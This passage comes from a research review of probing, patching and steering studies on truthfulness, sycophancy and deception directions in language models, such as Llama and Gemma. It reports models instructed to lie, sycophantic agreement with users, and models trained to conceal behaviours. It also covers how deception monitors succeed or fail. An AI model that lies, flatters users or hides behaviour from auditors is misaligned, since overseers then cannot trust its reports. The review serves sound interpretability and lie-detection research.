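The fitting method alone can change the direction. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) compared several ways of turning the same activations into a truthfulness vector, including PCA and summing the differences between activations for true and false answers. Their own method scales each difference to unit length before summing. They derived it as the maximum likelihood estimate if the scaled differences scatter evenly around a single underlying direction.

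They applied all these methods to LLaMA-2-Chat models, using Zou and colleagues' truthfulness rating prompt and six of their answer pairs. The study therefore compares ways of fitting a concept-prompted vector and does not test task-based extraction. Adding raw differences and adding normalised ones gave very similar directions, particularly from the middle layers onwards. The direction from PCA was much less similar to either.

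Accuracy on TruthfulQA changed little despite the different directions. Nguyen and Leng's method scored 59.7%, 56.2% and 71.1% on the 7B, 13B and 70B models, at most 2 points more than PCA. They also reran Zou and colleagues' PCA method on other benchmarks and mostly got similar results. The main exception was RACE, where the 70B model scored 62.7% rather than the reported 72.1%, and the 13B model 57.1% rather than 62.9%. These figures lower LAT's average accuracy on RACE by about 4 points, which removes a good part of its reported advantage over few-shot prompting.

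Adding a question to the prompt can change the direction much more. Poulis and colleagues found that directions from plain statements and directions from "Is the following correct?" prompts had low cosine similarity in early and middle layers on every task, and were almost perpendicular for simple facts. For arithmetic and counting, the directions became more similar in the last layers. Replacing the question prompt's final colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge, so the punctuation mark at which they recorded activations doesn't explain the difference.

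Probes trained on plain statements also lost accuracy when the prompt contained the question. The loss was large at certain layers for simple and negated facts, and large throughout for counting tasks. Probes therefore differ measurably depending on whether the model reads a statement or judges it, although both cases concern factual truth and neither involves an instruction to lie. A low cosine between a rating vector and an instruction vector is harder to interpret as a result, because the question alone could account for much of the difference.

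*Causality ≠ Invariance* (ICLR 2026) studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. It examined function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when they came from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The paper also identified concept vectors, which were more stable across formats and came from largely different parts of the model. These findings do not concern lying, but by analogy they are a further reason not to assume that two directions with a low cosine similarity represent different concepts.

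### Honest, neutral and deceptive instructions

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. The honest prompt described the model as an honest assistant and asked for correct labels, the deceptive prompt described it as dishonest and asked for incorrect labels, and the neutral prompt did neither. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled about 97% of affirmative statements correctly under the honest and neutral prompts, and 10% under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B went from 98% to 16%. Other models followed the deceptive instruction less, and Mistral-7B still labelled 92% correctly under that prompt.

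To find where the activations changed, Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features out of many possible ones. They compared the average features under each pair of prompts. In Llama, the features under honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those under honest and neutral prompts stayed close. They also found shifts on more varied statements, where a plot of the two main PCA directions no longer separated true from false.

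This helps determine whether the honest or the dishonest instruction changes the model more, which Zou and colleagues' design leaves open because it has no neutral reference. If their prompts behave like those of Long and colleagues, the honest instruction leaves the model close to its usual state, and most of the difference comes from the dishonest one. An honesty vector would then mainly measure the effect of telling the model to be dishonest.

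Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" from its activation just before the answer. Accuracy was high under all three prompts, with peaks near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the model preserves the fact and that later layers change which word it selects.

That doesn't follow from the probes' accuracy. They trained a separate probe for each prompt, and under the deceptive prompt the model's answer was usually the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the answer would predict the truth about as well with its sign reversed. The activation before a "False" must contain something that leads to "False", whether or not the model still represents the statement as true. Training a probe under the honest prompt and applying it under the deceptive one would be more informative, because its scores could either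 keep following the truth or reverse with the answer.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* ran a similar test using Zou and colleagues' instruction to be dishonest. It paired this instruction with true and false statements and labelled the true ones as lies, because they violated the user's request. With these labels, a probe that tracked factual truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, which fits neither. A probe trained on the dishonest prompts scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned to treat false statements as honest.

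A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. The activations must therefore contain a direction that fits all the labels, even though training on a single dataset didn't find it. But because the labels under the dishonest instruction follow the user's expectation, this direction doesn't purely represent factual truth.

### Sycophancy, factual falsehood and instructed lying

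Pandey extracted separate directions for factual falsehood, instructed lying and sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Each direction was the average difference in last-token activations between two kinds of prompt. For factual falsehood, Pandey gave the model a correct or incorrect answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was true or false. For sycophancy, the user stated a belief about the answer to a question and asked, "Am I correct?" The factual-falsehood and sycophancy prompts used different questions, so shared facts couldn't make the directions similar.

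The table shows the cosine between the sycophancy and factual-falsehood directions at late layers, with the 95th percentile from 500 permutations.

| Model | Cosine | Permutation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.728 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.664 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.593 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.519 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.469 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.437 | 0.38 |

All six cosines exceed their baselines, though in Llama-3.1-8B the margin is only 0.06. Pandey takes this as part of the evidence that a model registers the user's error and agrees anyway. However, both directions come from comparing wrong claims in the prompt with right ones, and neither depends on what the model goes on to say. Their similarity shows that a truth direction partly carries over when the question changes from "true or false" to "Am I correct?", but not that being truthful and lying share a direction.

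Pandey also says the factual-falsehood direction was constructed exactly like the truth directions of Marks and Tegmark and of Zou and colleagues, but the templates differ. Marks and Tegmark presented statements without a question, while Zou and colleagues asked for an amount of truthfulness and usually fitted the direction with PCA. Given the results of Poulis and colleagues and of Nguyen and Leng, we can't assume these differences are harmless.

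For instructed lying, one prompt told the model that it was dishonest and should assert a given wrong answer, and the other told it that it was honest and should answer truthfully. This comparison is closest to task-based extraction, but Pandey reports no cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the factual-falsehood direction. Pandey instead ranked attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, by how much their output changed between the two prompts of each pair.

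The top heads for sycophancy and factual falsehood overlapped by 40% to 87% across twelve models. In seven models, the overlap between the top heads for sycophancy and instructed lying was lower, from 25% in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B, but still at least five times chance.

Pandey compared all three tasks more directly in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 by tracing connections between heads. This means copying the activity on one connection from a run with a correct answer into a run with a wrong one, then measuring how far the output moves back towards the correct answer. In Gemma, the effects of 216 connections correlated at 0.973 to 0.996 between tasks, and the correlations in Phi-4 were similar. This is the study's best evidence that instructed lying and factual falsehood use the same mechanism. However, a few connections with very large effects can dominate such a correlation, and in Gemma the connections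 from shared heads had 88 to 355 times the effect of the others.

The results were less uniform in the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, where Pandey measured only the heads' direct effects on the output. The shared heads had 1,732 times the effect of other heads for factual falsehood and 2,248 times for sycophancy, but only 6 times for instructed lying. The shared heads are evidently involved in all three tasks, but instructed lying seems to depend on much else too. The prompts for instructed lying also differ more from each other, because only the dishonest one gives the model an answer to assert.

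### Shared components and shared directions

Two tasks can use the same heads without using the same direction. Pandey also tested agreement with opinions that have no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The top heads for this task overlapped with those for sycophancy and factual falsehood far more than expected by chance, but the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual one, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. A head can write different information in different contexts, so ranking highly on two tasks doesn't show that it writes the same information in both.

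A shared direction doesn't prove a shared mechanism either, because a model can represent the results of two different computations along the same direction, where later layers can use them in the same way. A model has to recall a fact to judge "Paris is in France" and do a calculation to judge "37 + 15 = 52". Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable at different depths for these two tasks, yet at layer 25 a probe trained on such sums also classified the facts almost perfectly.

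The cosine also depends on which vector represents a task. Pandey found that the weights of trained probes for sycophancy and factual falsehood were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1, even though the directions computed from average differences aligned. Pandey attributes this to trained probes also using features specific to their own datasets. This may also explain why Poulis and colleagues' directions, which were logistic regression weights, were nearly perpendicular, though their probes also transferred worse.

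Across models, a higher cosine also did not mean better transfer. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the highest cosine in the table, but a sycophancy probe in that model separated true from false statements with an AUROC of only 0.61. The AUROC was 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, which had lower cosines. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the cosines came from average differences rather than from the probes, but these results are enough to show that one can't infer a detector's performance from the cosine.

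*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports much weaker transfer between truth and sycophancy. Pandey attributes the disagreement to the extra features that trained probes pick up, but the two studies also define sycophancy differently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* labels cases by whether the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user or kept it, whereas Pandey labels them by whether the user was right. A truth direction could detect the user's mistake but still be a poor predictor of whether the model will go along with it.

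Training can also change how similar two directions are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In Llama 70B, probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it. The probe directions for truth and sycophancy also became less similar. Two reading vectors that are nearly the same in one version of a model may therefore differ more in the next.

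## What happens when the directions are used to change the model's output

A direction can predict lying perfectly without affecting what the model writes, and high accuracy and high cosine similarity can't rule this out. To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers use it to change the model's activations during a run and check whether the output changes.

They do this in three main ways. Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to an activation h:

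h′ = h + αv

Projecting out removes whatever part of h lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

If h is (3, 1) and v is (1, 0), steering with α = −4 gives (−1, 1), and projecting out v gives (0, 1). In activation patching, which doesn't need a vector, researchers run the model on two prompts, save some activations from one run and insert them at the same place in the other.

Steering tests whether pushing activations along v is enough to change the model's output, while projecting out v tests whether the model depends on it. Steering might change the output even when projecting out v does not, for example if the model also stores the same information along other directions. Zou and colleagues recommend both tests, but for honesty they report only steering.

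### Honesty control on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues first asked a model for a fact about the world, and it correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. When they subtracted their honesty vector from its activations, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. When a model was prompted to lie, adding the vector made it tell the truth instead. They report success in all cases, but don't say how many they tried.

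Their larger experiment returned to TruthfulQA and used a new pair of prompts, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". Although the wording mentions truth, this is task-based extraction, because the prompts tell the model how to behave and don't ask it to rate anything. The vectors came from general instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA. The researchers then repeated the standard scoring, which picks the most probable answer, while changing the activations. The table shows accuracy in percent for two LLaMA-2-Chat models:

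| Intervention | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Difference between the two prompts' last tokens | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA (additional training) | 42.3 | 47.5 |

Unlike a reading vector, which is the same for every question, a contrast vector is computed separately for each input. The model processes the same question and answer under both prompts, and the researchers add a quarter of the difference to its activations at every third layer in part of the network. This takes more than three times as much computation. LoRRA avoids this extra computation by training a small set of additional weights until the model's activations resemble those with the contrast vector added.

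The 54.0% is therefore not evidence for a single honesty direction. A fixed direction raised accuracy by 6.5 points in the 13B model and 3.1 in the 7B model, a real but modest effect. Zou and colleagues also found that prompting the model to be more truthful didn't raise its standard accuracy, so prompting alone doesn't explain the gains.

They take the improvement as further evidence that the models had been dishonest, but steering could also improve a model that was only imitating common text, by making popular misconceptions less probable.

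### Accurate directions that barely steer

Another experiment by Zou and colleagues, on utility, is the clearest warning against judging a direction by its accuracy. They compared five ways of getting a direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, first by how well each direction classified pleasant and unpleasant scenarios. Then they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier checked whether adding the direction produced the more positive continuation. Finally, they projected each direction out and measured how much accuracy fell.

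Logistic regression classified best, but steering with its direction changed the continuations little or not at all. A direction from the words "Love" and "Hate" classified and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. PCA had a clear effect in all three tests, and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's did best overall.

This comparison of fitting methods shows that a vector from a rating prompt can steer a model, at least for utility. It does not measure whether rating prompts or instructions give better vectors. None of the studies in this section tested steering with a truthfulness vector from the rating prompt.

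A small example shows how the best classifier can be a poor steering vector. Suppose the first number in an activation is t + n, where t is 1 for true text and −1 for false text and n is random noise, and the second number is n alone. The direction (1, −1) cancels the noise and recovers t exactly, so logistic regression will favour it. The difference between the average true and average false activations is (2, 0), which classifies worse because the noise remains, but it is the change that occurs when false text becomes true. Adding (1, −1) to the activation of a false text raises its score by the full 2, but it moves the first number only half as far as it should and changes the second, which should stay the same.

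In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested for this pattern in deception. They paired honest and deceptive instructions with 306 true facts, as in the Apollo probe, and fitted directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by logistic regression and by subtracting averages. They used each direction both to detect deception and to steer the model.

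They measured steering in two ways. In the first, the model read a transcript and answered whether the assistant in it was deceptive. If P is the probability of "YES" minus that of "NO", the effect of steering is

(P_steered − P_honest) / (P_deceptive − P_honest)

where all three are averages, and P_steered comes from honest transcripts with the vector added. An effect of 1 means that steering moved the model's verdict on honest transcripts all the way to its usual verdict on deceptive ones. In the second, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it for deception from 1 to 10.

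On new facts in the training format, the difference of averages had an effect of 1.53 at the highest strength, compared with 0.13 for logistic regression. The difference of averages had less effect on other material. On scenarios where the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt, it detected deception with an AUROC of 0.992, but its steering effect was only 0.046. On role-plays the effect was 0.349, though steering at the same strength in the opposite direction also made the model more likely to answer "YES".

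The model's own replies changed much less than its verdicts. The average deception score stayed within 1.4 points of its starting value of 2.1 on the identical-answer scenarios, and within 1.3 points of 6.7 on the role-plays. The coherence of the role-play replies fell sharply at the extreme steering strengths. So the vector mainly affected how the model judged a transcript, although it came from honest and deceptive instructions and should therefore capture something about the model's conduct.

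These results come from 24 replies per setting, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. Bajwa and Poesio also steered the model only when the prompt asked for honest behaviour, so they didn't test whether the vectors could make a deceptive model honest.

### Patching an honest run into a lying one

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used patching to find where in the model an instruction to lie takes effect. They asked LLaMA-2-70B-chat whether simple statements were true or false, with system prompts that told it to be honest or to lie. To get consistent lies, they also had to write the start of the reply, such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". On scientific facts, accuracy was 96.2% under the honest prompt and 4.4% under the main lying prompt. Since 4.4% is far below chance, the model must be using the right answer to choose the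 wrong one.

Researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Copying layers 19 to 23 of the model's 80 raised accuracy to 63%. They then left out one head at a time and found that only 46 heads in those layers, or 0.9% of all heads in the model, made any difference on 50 test statements. Copying just these 46 raised accuracy further, to 83.0%.

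The researchers chose the heads using one lying prompt and one topic, so other prompts and topics are a fair test of how far the effect generalizes. This table uses the same question and reply opening throughout. Accuracy under the honest prompt was 96.2% on scientific facts and about 65% on chemical elements.

| What the lying prompt calls for | Facts, lying | Facts, patched | Elements, lying | Elements, patched |
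|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the wrong answer (used to choose the heads) | 4.4% | 83.0% | 15.1% | 46.0% |
| Answering in "a lying manner" | 2.5% | 88.1% | 23.7% | 49.6% |
| Answering in "a deceptive manner" | 8.2% | 88.7% | 30.2% | 54.0% |
| Answering in "an inaccurate manner" | 2.5% | 44.0% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

The effect carried over well to "lying" and "deceptive" but only partly to "inaccurate". The wording seems to change how the model arrives at a false answer, which is another reason not to treat these words as interchangeable when extracting a vector. The opening of the reply also mattered. With a different opening, patching under the "lying" prompt brought accuracy to 98.1% on facts and 91.4% on elements, about the same as under the honest prompt.

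Patching only the final token raised accuracy on facts from 4.4% to 8.8%, while patching the last five tokens raised it to 35.2% and the last fifteen to 70.4%. The contribution of these heads is evidently spread over many tokens, even though a probe may need only one token to predict the answer.

Campbell and colleagues found supporting evidence with probes on the heads' outputs. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on the honest run also worked on the lying run, some with about 90% accuracy. In later layers, the accuracy of many fell to as little as 10%, which means they usually gave the opposite of the correct answer. They suggest that the model first computes whether the statement is true and then negates the result around layers 19 to 23. They also removed linear information about truth from five layers at a time, and the model's accuracy changed most when those were layers 19 to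 23 or 25 to 29.

If Campbell and colleagues' account is right, the choice of layer matters, because a truth vector from before the reversal would still score a lie as false, while one from after it would follow the answer the model is about to give. But patching copies everything the chosen heads output, which could include the effect of the honest instruction. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that what flips may represent truth, intent or just the answer word, and that a one-word answer to an instruction is a simplified case of lying.

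### Steering towards honesty

In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) tried to make the effect of steering permanent. He extracted a vector from LLaMA-2-13B-chat by pairing honest personas with correct answers and dishonest personas with wrong ones, then trained the model's weights so that its activations pointed along the vector. On 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the tuned model more honest than the original on 71.4% and less honest on 19.1%. Ordinary steering did worse than tuning, but the difference was not significant in such small samples.

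*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) reports much broader effects. In each of its 50 training scenarios, Llama 3.3 70B is told that it made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model writes a reply to each prompt, so the training text is on-policy. The researchers then fit a logistic regression to activations averaged over each reply.

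Their direction steers the model's output well even though it comes from logistic regression. Here, logistic regression gave a direction close to the difference between the average activations.

On new scenarios with a dishonest prompt, steering raised the model's honesty score from about 23 out of 100 to between 62 and 77, depending on the method. The score under an honest prompt was about 93. Results were best near layer 26 of 80, and in Qwen3.6-27B near layer 32 of 64. The same Llama vector then worked in settings unlike the training scenarios:

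| Setting | Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty score | 53.6% | 75.5–81.2% |
| Among Us, a game in which impostors must lie to win | Games won by the impostors' opponents | 49% | 80–95% |
| AuditBench, models trained to conceal a behaviour | Hidden behaviours that an investigating model discovered | 42–44% | 83–91% |
| A model made broadly harmful by narrow training | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 74.6–79.4% |

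The last two rows are the most interesting for lie detection because the researchers took the vector from the original model and applied it to versions that had been trained further. Whatever the vector acts on must have survived that training. *AxBench* had found that prompting and fine-tuning worked better than steering, but the researchers attribute their success with steering to the contrast data and the choice of layer. The sharp peak at certain layers supports their explanation about layer choice. These results all come from one dataset, so testing whether the contrast data also mattered would require comparing vectors from several.

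Some of the improvement may come from making the model less capable rather than more honest. The simplest method adds the same vector to every token. A second method changes only tokens that score below the classifier's threshold, moving them to a fixed value typical of honest replies. On Llama, both methods badly damaged ordinary answers, and a judge preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones only about 9% of the time. The 95% result in Among Us comes from the second method, so the impostors may have lost partly because they played worse. A gentler method moves each low-scoring token in proportion to its distance below the threshold. Its ordinary answers won about 42% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no damage, so its 80% result in Among Us is more convincing evidence of honesty.

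### How much a steering result says about a detector

Zou and colleagues argue that a method for reading a model's representations deserves more trust if it can also control the model's output. This is partly reasonable, because if adding a vector makes a model more honest in several unrelated settings, the vector probably isn't just a by-product of the words in the training prompts. It must change something that the rest of the model's computation depends on.

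A vector must meet different conditions for steering and detection. Steering works if later layers respond when v is added, while detection works only if h · v already differs between lies and honest answers. If every reply in a test had the same projection onto v, the AUROC would be 0.5 however strongly the vector steered. Luikham also found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always occur together.

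In Herbster and colleagues' results, activations from ordinary tasks often scored near or below the honesty threshold, which is why the method that moves low-scoring tokens to a fixed value did so much damage. Steering with the direction made the model more honest, but a monitor with the same threshold would have raised constant false alarms on harmless text.

A direction that steers the model weakly can still be useful for detecting deception. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, logistic regression had the highest AUROC on new kinds of deception, though only 0.722, and was among the worst methods for steering. A detector can rely on a by-product of lying if it reliably accompanies the lie, but it may not continue to do so after further training.

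Detection and steering can also be combined. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) applied a probe to a model's activations before the model decided how to act, and steered only the cases that the probe flagged. Without steering, half of the test cases were honest. The share of honest outcomes peaked at a steering strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonest outcomes fell further but invalid ones increased, so counting only dishonest outcomes would have made the stronger setting look better than it was.
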